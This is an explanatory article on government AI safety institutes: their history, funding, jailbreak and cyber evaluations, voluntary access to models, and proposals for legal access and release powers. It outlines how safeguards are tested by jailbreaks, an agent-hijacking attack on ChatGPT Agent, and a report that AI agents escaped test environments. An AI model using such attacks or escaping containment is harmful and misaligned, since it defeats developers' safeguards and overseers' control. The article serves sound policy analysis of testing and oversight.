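# What AI safety institutes should do: think-tank and academic assessments

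## What AI safety institutes are and how outsiders first described them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan set up a third in February 2024, and several other governments followed. Some, including the UK and US institutes, have since changed their names. Neither of those two began with the legal power to make a company hand over a model or to stop its release. Think tanks and academics have argued ever since over whether this lack of power is a strength or a defect, and over what a small body of specialists should spend its time on.

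The idea of an AI safety institute came from the UK, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, then relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute in November at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. At the same summit, the US government launched its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Japan, which had led the G7's talks on AI governance in 2023, put its institute in an information-technology agency under its economy ministry. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes this history and was an early attempt to identify what the institutes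 had in common.

### Evaluations

The institutes' main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a scoring method, runs the model on the tasks, and compares its score with other models' scores, human performance or a threshold. Araujo and colleagues emphasize the threshold. They argue that a safety evaluation is useful to governments because passing or failing it should trigger an action chosen in advance.

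By May 2024 the UK institute had tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could use to cause harm, whether they could carry out long sequences of actions in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get past their safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a "jailbreak" is a wording that gets round the refusal. To test safeguards, an evaluator starts with a list of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, a public benchmark on which the UK institute drew. The evaluator puts each request to the model plainly, then again inside a jailbreak, and counts how often the model complies. If the count rises sharply with the jailbreaks, the safeguard is weak, but a count that stays low shows only that these particular jailbreaks fail, not that the model is safe.

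What an institute can test depends on which models it can access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an institute can test one without the developer's consent. The US institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, according to NIST. Testing a closed model that is already on sale takes little more than an account. Before a closed model goes on sale, an institute needs the developer's cooperation, usually called pre-deployment access. Anthropic gave the UK institute this access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the US institute also saw the results. Companies also supply some of the tests. In October 2026, the data firm Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks made in partnership with the US institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

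### The "first wave"

Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with something like an AI safety institute in October 2024. They called the institutes in the UK, the US and Japan a "first wave" because all three grew out of the process that led to Bletchley and shared a design.

The institutes were technical bodies inside government. The US institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other as a safety method. Their mandate covered the safety of advanced AI, while other ministries and agencies kept responsibility for broader AI policy. They had no regulatory powers, which Araujo and colleagues thought was mostly helpful.

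They also had three functions, which were research, standards and cooperation. Research covered how to test models and make them safer. One British example is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards are agreed written methods for building, testing or managing AI systems. An institute could help develop a standard by working out good practice and writing it down, or later help set it by turning the guideline into an official and often enforceable rule. Cooperation covered the summits, an international network of institutes that governments launched in Seoul in May 2024, and a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Evaluation was central to all three functions because research improved the tests, standards fixed which tests counted, and shared tests let governments compare their findings.

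This description of the institutes in 2024 was partly a description of plans. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Of the other two "first wave" countries, the US had a detailed programme and some signs of having started on it. Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own, so it expected to use other people's tests. Araujo and colleagues' comparison of the seven jurisdictions shows how much the institutes differed. Most of its figures come from *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a September 2024 survey by another think tank, CFG.

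| Jurisdiction | Activities in 2024 | Funding | How Araujo and colleagues classed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 | First wave |
| US | Evaluations, developing and setting standards | $10 million for 2024/2025 | First wave |
| Japan | Evaluations, developing standards | Unclear | First wave |
| EU (AI Office) | Codes of practice and regulation, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up | Contemporary but distinct |
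| Singapore (Digital Trust Centre) | Research | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Potentially similar |
| Canada | Evaluations | C$50 million | Potentially similar |
| France (AI Evaluation Center) | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear | Potentially a new trend |

The British total of £100 million is about ten times the American figure, but spread evenly to 2030 it comes to about £15 million a year, roughly twice the American figure. Staff numbers differed more, with dozens of researchers in the UK and around a dozen people in total in the US.

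The EU AI Office is hard to classify because much of its work resembles that of a safety institute. It has an AI safety unit, treats evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity, and was due to represent the EU in the international network. But it also enforces the EU's AI Act, and CFG, too, draws the line at enforcement. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Developers can follow a code of practice drawn up for this purpose or prove their compliance in some more burdensome way. A bad test result in the EU can therefore become evidence about whether a company has met a legal duty, whereas in the UK and US in 2024, companies and governments could choose whether to act on one.

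Araujo and colleagues also recorded criticisms that the first wave of institutes focused too narrowly, duplicated the work of existing institutions, and were too close to the industry whose models they tested.

### Names, money and remits since 2024

The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), it would stay inside the agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, so the new name does not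 limit the institute to future systems. The international network has also dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

The US institute's duties have changed less than its name. SSTI, an American science-policy non-profit, listed the duties that the Commerce Department announced in 2025. The first items on that list reappear almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI", in the current remit on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It helps industry write voluntary standards and assesses foreign systems for hidden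 vulnerabilities. The institute, which had no regulatory powers in 2024, is now also supposed to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

The US institute's budget has not grown. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. That implies a UK budget of about $80 million a year, so the gap is much wider than the 2024 figures showed. The US institute also had no permanent director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

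Access to unreleased models rests on agreements. The US institute signed its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A month later President Trump built a second channel, largely around other agencies. The text of Executive Order 14409 is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and its third section works like this:

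- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work of developing a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
- Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building falls in that class. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
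- All of this is voluntary, and nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

The order does not mention the US institute, and it mentions the institute's parent agency only as a body for the lead agencies to consult. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) nonetheless describes the institute as having a role in the administration's testing before deployment. Outsiders cannot easily judge how large that role is, because the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

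Control of the institute has been moving in the same direction. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In October, reports emerged of a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, and in November two former officials told ABC News that the institute had been asked to report there informally. These accounts rely on unnamed sources but are consistent with each other. Some publication has continued. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the first reports of the restriction. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on the institute's draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what its users can do. The restriction seems to mostly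 affect reports about American models, which are the ones that need a developer's cooperation to test early.

### Four separate choices

Proposals to "strengthen" an AI safety institute can mean quite different things, and a government could adopt any of them without the rest.

A legislature could give an institute a statutory footing, meaning that a law establishes it and sets out its duties. Neither main institute started with one. Ministers created the UK institute within a government department, and the US institute owes its current form to executive decisions, so the administration could rename it, redirect it and restrict its publications without a vote in Congress. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, includes a section on the US institute. But a statutory footing doesn't by itself place any obligation on companies. A law could require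 an institute to test every frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time) and still leave every developer free to refuse.

Access power is the legal power to require a developer to hand over a model, or information about it, for testing. Neither the American agreements nor the 30-day window in the executive order includes this power. Without it, an institute can always test models that are already public, but it can test unreleased ones only as long as developers find it worthwhile to cooperate.

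Release power is a legal power to set conditions on a model's release, or to delay, block or reverse it. It is separate from access power, though people often discuss the two together. An inspector might have the right to examine every model but then be able only to tell ministers or the public. A regulator might block releases based on the companies' own test results, without examining any models itself. Either power could also belong to a separate regulator that takes the institute's advice.

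An institute can divide its staff's time among different kinds of work without a new law. The same specialists could test models for a coming release, draft standards, or do longer-range work such as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. By 2024, governments had made different choices. Japan's institute left research and development to others, the UK institute left official standards to a hub led by the Alan Turing Institute, and the US institute, with the smallest known budget of the three, planned to do some of each kind of work.

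## The case for a technical institute without regulatory powers

The first AI safety institutes had no regulatory powers, and Araujo and colleagues think this is probably the right choice in most countries. Their reasons appear in different parts of their report but form a single argument.

The case for such an institute starts with how much faster advanced AI changes than most of what governments deal with. To keep up, a government needs specialists who already understand the newest models and can start testing one at short notice. Companies compete for the same people and usually pay more, but a government can instead offer public-spirited work among other experts, without much bureaucracy.

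Regulatory powers would put this at risk. Araujo and colleagues point out that an agency needs more procedure to be fair and open the closer it comes to deciding who gets money, benefits or jobs. The same is true of an agency that decides whether a company may sell a product. The company will want notice, written reasons and a right of appeal, and the people who ran the tests will spend their time preparing evidence for lawyers. Such decisions also attract political pressure because so much money depends on them. An institute that only tests and advises avoids most of this procedure and pressure.

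A developer that opens an unreleased model to outsiders reveals trade secrets and possibly serious faults. If the outsiders can fine it or block the release, it has a reason to show them no more than the law requires. Its engineers can be frank with an institute that lacks these powers, and the faults may come to light while there is still time to fix them. Araujo and colleagues therefore expect institutes to work better with industry when other agencies do the regulating.

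However, they also think that being part of the government probably helped the institutes get access, because companies expected stronger enforcement if they refused. So companies may cooperate with an institute without regulatory powers partly because they fear what a more powerful body would do. That arrangement can work, but the testers' position weakens whenever legislation looks unlikely.

Araujo and colleagues also give the case for a single agency with both the expertise and the powers. It could write rules that are technically sounder and suit industry better, and outside experts might find it easier to contribute. A separate regulator has to learn what a test can establish from the people who have run it. Araujo and colleagues leave open how to balance these benefits against the advantages of a body without powers.

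Neither the British nor the American institute had regulatory powers, so comparing them provides a rough check on the argument. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the UK institute "highly effective" and note that it has recruited top technical people at lower salaries than companies pay. The US institute, with a much smaller budget, has struggled to keep a director. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the UK institute, told CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, that its success came from early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. Lacking powers may have helped with the freedom to operate, but it doesn't produce funding or political will.

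### What voluntary testing has changed

If voluntary testing works, it should make models safer. CEPA's 2026 commentary credits the UK institute with evaluating more than 30 frontier models, finding over a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and publishing an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a week. According to the commentary, OpenAI fixed all the GPT-5 weaknesses before release. The original accounts of this work are more modest. Marta Granados Hernández, who wrote the commentary, is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and the institute tests Google's models.

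The figure of 30 comes from the institute. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, counted 16 models by November 2024. Beaumont (2025), its director a year later, put the total at more than 30 in *Our 2025 year in review*. But the institute also tests models that are already public, so the total does not show how many models developers shared before release, or how many of those they then changed.

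OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the testing of GPT-5. It describes work that began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across a whole class of forbidden requests, in this case those about biological weapons. OpenAI gave them access that ordinary users don't have, to versions of the models without some of the guardrails, prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. It also switched off individual defences so that the testers could examine the others separately. The testers attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

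This testing produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers that detect misuse. OpenAI changed the product's configuration to fix one group of faults that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. This is good evidence that voluntary testing changed a widely used product. It does not fully support CEPA's version, because OpenAI does not say that it fixed everything before release. OpenAI says the testers could still find universal attacks near the end of testing, although these now required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

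The US institute's best-documented case involved a faster repair. In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and its team found two new flaws. The team first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access had helped the team learn how the system worked, but the team attacked the version already on the market.

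The AI Security Institute quickly informed the public about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, though informing the public is a different achievement from changing a model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

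Other writers have been less careful with the finding. CEPA's commentary turns it into a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, published in the same month as the evaluation, makes the opposite error, reporting that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, although the institute had not tested it on them.

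These cases don't show how often testing fails to change anything, because institutes and developers choose which cases to publicise, and both have more reason to publicise a fault that was fixed than one that was left alone. For its first two years the UK institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Ilott and Leung explain that the results often contain sensitive material. That is a fair reason, since a description of a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous, but it means that the public is least likely to hear about the most serious weaknesses. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the institutes. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards, which took more than 5,000 hours, might have found some of the same faults.

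### Proposals to make the US institute permanent

Several American proposals would keep testing voluntary but establish the institute in statute. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) argues that without a statute, a department could redirect or even abolish the institute. Changes since then support this argument, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the staff's informal reporting to the White House as raising concerns about the institute's independence.

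Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) proposes that Congress permanently authorise the institute inside NIST, with adequate funding and well-paid, nonpartisan experts. Staff would spend most of their time testing frontier models for risks to national security and public safety. The paper does not propose giving the institute power to demand access to models or block their release. Companies would participate voluntarily, under pressure from customers. Brookings cites NIST's work on facial recognition as a precedent. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily submitted their algorithms, and NIST has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds, which lets buyers compare products.

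The facial recognition precedent fits frontier models badly. A ranking puts pressure on a vendor only if buyers can see it, and the administration has reportedly restricted what the US institute publishes about leading models. Buyers also benefit directly from accurate facial recognition. When a model helps someone make a weapon, the harm falls mostly on people who never bought the model, so customers have much less reason to pay for protection against it.

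The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organisation, has published a larger plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It would turn the institute into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67–155 million, roughly 7 to 15 times the present one. Setting it up would cost another $155–275 million. Besides evaluating models, CAISI+ would research alignment and security and warn the President of emergencies. Its director would by law be the President's principal adviser on AI risks, and could add threat assessments to the daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. Congress would authorise the body for five years at first, with an outside review after three, and later make its core functions permanent.

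The FAS plan therefore settles the institute's statutory basis and sets out in some detail how it would use its staff. Between 40 and 60 per cent would do technical research, including evaluations, and another 25 to 35 per cent would do security work such as attacking models to find weaknesses. The plan is cautious about powers, recommending that the White House study whether the institute needs subpoenas, access to models or oversight of computing power, and report any gaps to Congress. It does not propose giving the institute power over model releases. The plan's central weakness is the lack of access power. Some of the tests it describes need a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and it budgets for a highly secure facility to hold them, but developers would decide whether to send any.

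The House Science Committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's latest bill to establish the institute in law in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte had also tried in 2024, when leading AI developers supported authorisation. Their support makes sense because a permanent institute that tests voluntarily offers them government expertise on weapons and cyber-attacks but can't force them to do anything.

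In 2024 the UK government announced that it planned to put its institute on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards "the power and independence" that the institute needed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that two years later the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

### Dependence on the companies

The UK government credits "close working relationships" with developers with getting vulnerabilities fixed before models are widely used. The main objection to a purely voluntary institute is that such closeness could lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to check, even if nobody is corrupt.

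Companies can influence the institute most directly through access to their models. The institute needs their goodwill to see models early, and it can't count on getting it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). A company can also limit testing without refusing it. The work on GPT-5 relied on tools and settings that OpenAI prepared specially for the testers, and a developer that disliked a harsh report could offer an ordinary account next time, or share the model only a few days before launch. Staff who know this have a reason to soften their wording or avoid awkward questions.

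Recruitment can have a similar effect. Most people who have built frontier models did so at the companies whose models the institutes test. The UK institute hired from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, which helped companies trust it, according to CEPA's commentary. But former employees may share their old colleagues' sense of which risks are normal, and anyone who hopes to return to a better-paid job in industry has a reason not to make enemies there. Joint projects add to this effect, and Beaumont lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind, with shared data and joint publications, among the institute's achievements of 2025.

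Araujo and colleagues also report a concern about basing oversight on voluntary commitments that began in industry. In 2024, 16 companies promised governments in Seoul that they would identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, but the companies write their own safety policies. Checking a model against such a policy can reveal that the company broke its own rules, but not that the rules were too weak. A voluntary system that seems to work may also reduce support for regulation, which would remove one of the companies' reasons to cooperate.

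It is hard to tell how far any of this has happened. Both institutes have published unwelcome findings. In November 2024 the US institute reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Brookings recounts. The UK institute found that every model it tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to Raconteur, a business magazine. But the 22 models were anonymous, so readers could not tell whose was worst.

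Araujo and colleagues suggest transparency as one remedy. The UK institute had published only two detailed evaluations when Raconteur's article appeared, but its record has improved since, notably with the Mythos results. The most useful thing to publish would be what developers left unfixed. An institute could state how many serious weaknesses it found in each model and how many remained at release, without describing any of them. As long as access is voluntary, though, a company that dislikes those terms can decline the test, so transparency is hardest to secure where the institute most depends on the company.

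Their other remedy is to leave regulation to other agencies, which the institute would advise. This limits the damage from capture, because an institute without powers has no licences to give away and a regulator can compare its advice with other evidence. But it only works if there is a regulator to advise. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) finds no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. The American executive order of June 2026 does not create a regulator either. Until one exists, the two remedies can make capture easier to notice and less harmful, but the institutes will still need the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

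## The case for legal powers over AI developers

Some critics of voluntary testing want a law that would allow testing without the companies' permission. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, made an early version of this argument in *Safety first?*, an essay published in May 2024, six months after the UK's AI safety institute opened. By then it had spoken to dozens of people who work on evaluations, and to experts on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals.

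Before the Bletchley Park summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the UK institute test their latest models before release. Ada cites press reports that three of the four major developers failed to provide the requested access. When developers did give access, testers could usually only send the model prompts and read its answers. They could not inspect the training data, which made it harder to tell whether the model had dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test for. A developer could also sell a different version from the one it gave testers, and small changes to a product can undo its safety features.

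Ada contrasts this with drug approval. A drug company has to meet a regulator's standards for quality, safety and effectiveness. It may help decide what the clinical trials measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug can be sold. In Ada's view, AI testing in 2024 was like a system in which the drug company set the standards and nobody could refuse approval.

Ada therefore wanted Parliament to give the UK institute and sector regulators two kinds of power. An access power would let them demand models, training data and documentation from companies, which would have to comply to operate in the UK. A release power would let them block models or products that looked too dangerous and take unsafe ones off the market.

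This would be expensive. Ada estimates that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and it expects regulating AI to cost more because of the skills and computing power involved. It suggests that industry could pay through fees or levies, as drug and finance companies already do. In 2024, £100 million was several times the UK institute's annual funding. The institute's budget has since grown to more than half that amount, but it pays for testing and research, not inspectors or lawyers.

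### Whether testing needs a release power

Ada's boldest claim, that evaluating models is "meaningless" without the power to block the dangerous ones, is wrong if taken literally. OpenAI changed its safeguards because of what the UK and US institutes found, though neither institute could have stopped a launch. The access OpenAI gave in 2025 also went well beyond the prompting Ada had described a year earlier. In the same essay, Ada accepts that evaluations have some value for exploring what models can do, and that public research can produce evidence for regulators and campaigners.

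The claim is more convincing when limited to cases where the only adequate remedy is to delay a launch for months while a competitor goes ahead, because a company then has much more reason to resist. The best-documented repairs took OpenAI some engineering time but did not require it to give up a product. At present the UK government can only ask a company to hold back a system. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, telling developers that if they cannot control the risks adequately, "do not release the system". A legal power over releases would let the government order a developer to hold a system back.

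Ada's essay describes two kinds of power over releases. Under an approval system, like the one for drugs, a product stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe enough. Under a veto, a product goes on sale unless the regulator finds that it is too dangerous. The two systems lead to similar decisions when the tests are good, but when the tests are poor, a veto lets through models that nobody can assess, while an approval system keeps them out.

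Ada argues that the tests are poor. If so, a regulator with a veto would seldom have enough evidence to use it, and a strict approval system might keep almost every general-purpose model off the market. Drug regulators avoid this problem partly because they know roughly how patients will use a drug. Ada points out that nobody knows as much about how people will use a general-purpose model, and it wants sector regulators to help test AI products in the settings where people use them. This makes sense for a medical or financial product, but it leaves the regulator of the underlying model without a clear standard for approval.

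### Who should hold the powers

Ada has since changed its mind about who should hold these powers. In 2024 it wanted to give them to the UK institute and existing sector regulators. In its report of 13 July 2026, it instead calls for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene after finding harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Ada now praises the UK institute's technical capacity as world-class, but objects that the institute depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to anyone who can act on its findings.

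Araujo and colleagues worried that regulatory powers would take up an institute's specialists' time with procedure and make developers less frank with them. The newer proposal is better in one respect, because a separate regulator would handle hearings and appeals and the specialists could go on testing.

Even with a separate regulator, developers may still not be frank with the institute. If the institute passes its findings to the regulator, developers will soon treat its testers as inspectors. If it doesn't, the regulator has to repeat the tests or rely on the companies' own results. A law could list what the institute must report, such as serious weaknesses that remain at release, and let it keep the rest of its conversations with engineers confidential. Developers would then know in advance which admissions could get them into trouble.

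The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a different design in 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. A principles-based law states the result that companies must achieve, such as keeping a dangerous model secure, and lets them choose any method that the regulator finds adequate. This approach suits AI well because a rule that named a particular test could be out of date within months. But companies cannot be sure what will satisfy the regulator, and a timid regulator can accept almost anything.

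The Centre's proposal covers the development of AI as well as its use. The UK government had asked existing regulators to oversee the use of AI, but had left the development of frontier models alone. A power over releases would leave much of that gap open, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments. A release power would have applied to those agents only if their developers were about to put them on the market.

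The committee's report of 18 November 2026 lists weak controls on training and internal use as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework. Other gaps include the lack of statutory access to models, of safety evidence before release, and of power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The report also calls for a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would apply whether or not an official had examined the model.

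The committee is more definite than Ada or the Centre that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. This division of labour is reasonable, because a tester can estimate how much a model would help someone to make a weapon but has no special authority to say how much help is tolerable in return for the model's benefits. But giving ministers the decision exposes it to the political pressure that independent regulators are supposed to resist. Parliament could reduce this danger by requiring ministers to set the limits publicly and in advance, and leaving a regulator to apply them to particular models.

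### The access dispute of September 2026

A dispute in September 2026 gives some idea of what these powers could achieve. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute that month. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the administration wanted to make US systems secure before partners received the models.

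The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The two newspaper reports are seventeen days apart, but the interruption may have lasted longer. The next day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the government had worked with the developers and the US to "retain access", and that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The statement names only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. It therefore does not establish how much access those two companies restored.

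An existing access power would have given the UK a real advantage. Because the White House had only requested the companies' cooperation, they could have replied that British law left them no choice. But the administration could then have issued an order. Stan writes that earlier in 2026 it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An American company facing contradictory orders from London and Washington would probably obey Washington, because its headquarters, staff and most valuable computers are in the United States.

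The law's effect would also depend on its wording. Ada's 2024 version makes access a condition of operating in the UK, which gives a company a reason to comply only if it wants to sell there. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, so it had no British sales of that model to lose. A broader law could threaten the company's other British business, though that would be a severe penalty for complying with a request from its own government.

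A British power to block releases could have kept Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models off the UK market until the institute had tested them. This would have given both companies a commercial reason to lobby the White House. But British businesses would have had to do without the models in the meantime, and a foreign hacker could still have used them against British networks. The power would not have affected Mythos 5.1, which had no British release.

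A separate regulator would have made the least difference. It could have demanded the companies' own test results and safety plans, which the companies might have been able to provide without handing over a model. But it could not have negotiated with the White House as ministers did. If the law had required it to penalise the companies during those talks, it might even have made an agreement harder to reach.

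All three powers would have been more useful in 2024, when Ada's account suggests that the developers, not a foreign government, were the obstacle. The two disputes therefore support different policies. A law can overcome a company's reluctance to cooperate, but if the American government opposes access to American models, getting it depends mainly on diplomacy.

A British law could at least avoid needless conflict with Washington. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes the early access in the US executive order of June 2026 as an exclusive preview for the US government. Britain could avoid demanding access at the same time by requiring only that testing take place before a UK release, provided that developers left enough time for it after the American preview.

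### Objections to British powers

The September dispute is one example of a wider difficulty. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, which are outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. This is a limited objection to a power over releases, because countries routinely control what foreign companies may sell to their citizens. A drug made in New Jersey, for example, needs approval before British patients can buy it.

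The objection is much stronger for open-weight models. The UK institute can test them without a legal power of access, but a power over release is almost useless once the weights are public, because people can copy them and run them on their own computers. A regulator would have to act before publication, often against a Chinese developer with little to lose in Britain. The committee lists the weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap, and is asking for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. If governments could agree on a convention, it would address this problem better than any British regulator could.

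Companies might also respond to regulation by keeping their products out of the UK. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the country must avoid this because it has no general-purpose model developer of its own and needs the latest models to find and fix weaknesses in its software. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

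These figures show that the risk is real, but not that a frontier AI law would make it much worse. The UK had no such law, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU has a far more demanding law, yet its rate is only four percentage points higher, and other European rules may explain some of the difference. But the UK is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving it. Following Ada's advice to align access requirements with those of the EU and the US would reduce the risk, since a company could then prepare one set of evidence for several governments.

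Britain could lose access to AI models even if it chose not to regulate their developers. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that the US government has shown it can order powerful American models withdrawn from service. British users would then lose them.

Another objection is that compulsory tests are of little use if evaluators cannot measure what a model can do. Even with a legal power to access models, the institute would still have to work out which tests to run. A company could comply fully, pass a weak test and advertise the result as official proof of safety, which would make the public more confident without making anyone safer.

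This justifies caution about approval decisions, but it is a poor argument against access. Some of the difficulty in measuring models comes from restricted access, as Ada's point about training data illustrates. Testers who can examine a model's internal workings and training, or switch off its safeguards, can investigate more than testers who can only type prompts. Parliament could therefore grant access powers first and add a broad power over releases once the tests are more reliable. In the meantime, it could allow ministers or a regulator to halt a model in an emergency, when there is strong evidence of serious danger. The drawback is that a model could do harm before the evidence was strong enough to halt it.

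### Where UK legislation stands

The UK has moved towards emergency powers and cyber-security rules more than towards a general law on frontier models. The government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most advanced AI development but had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* appeared in 2025. In early September 2026, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Members of the House of Lords were asking for an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). Either would be a release power for exceptional cases.

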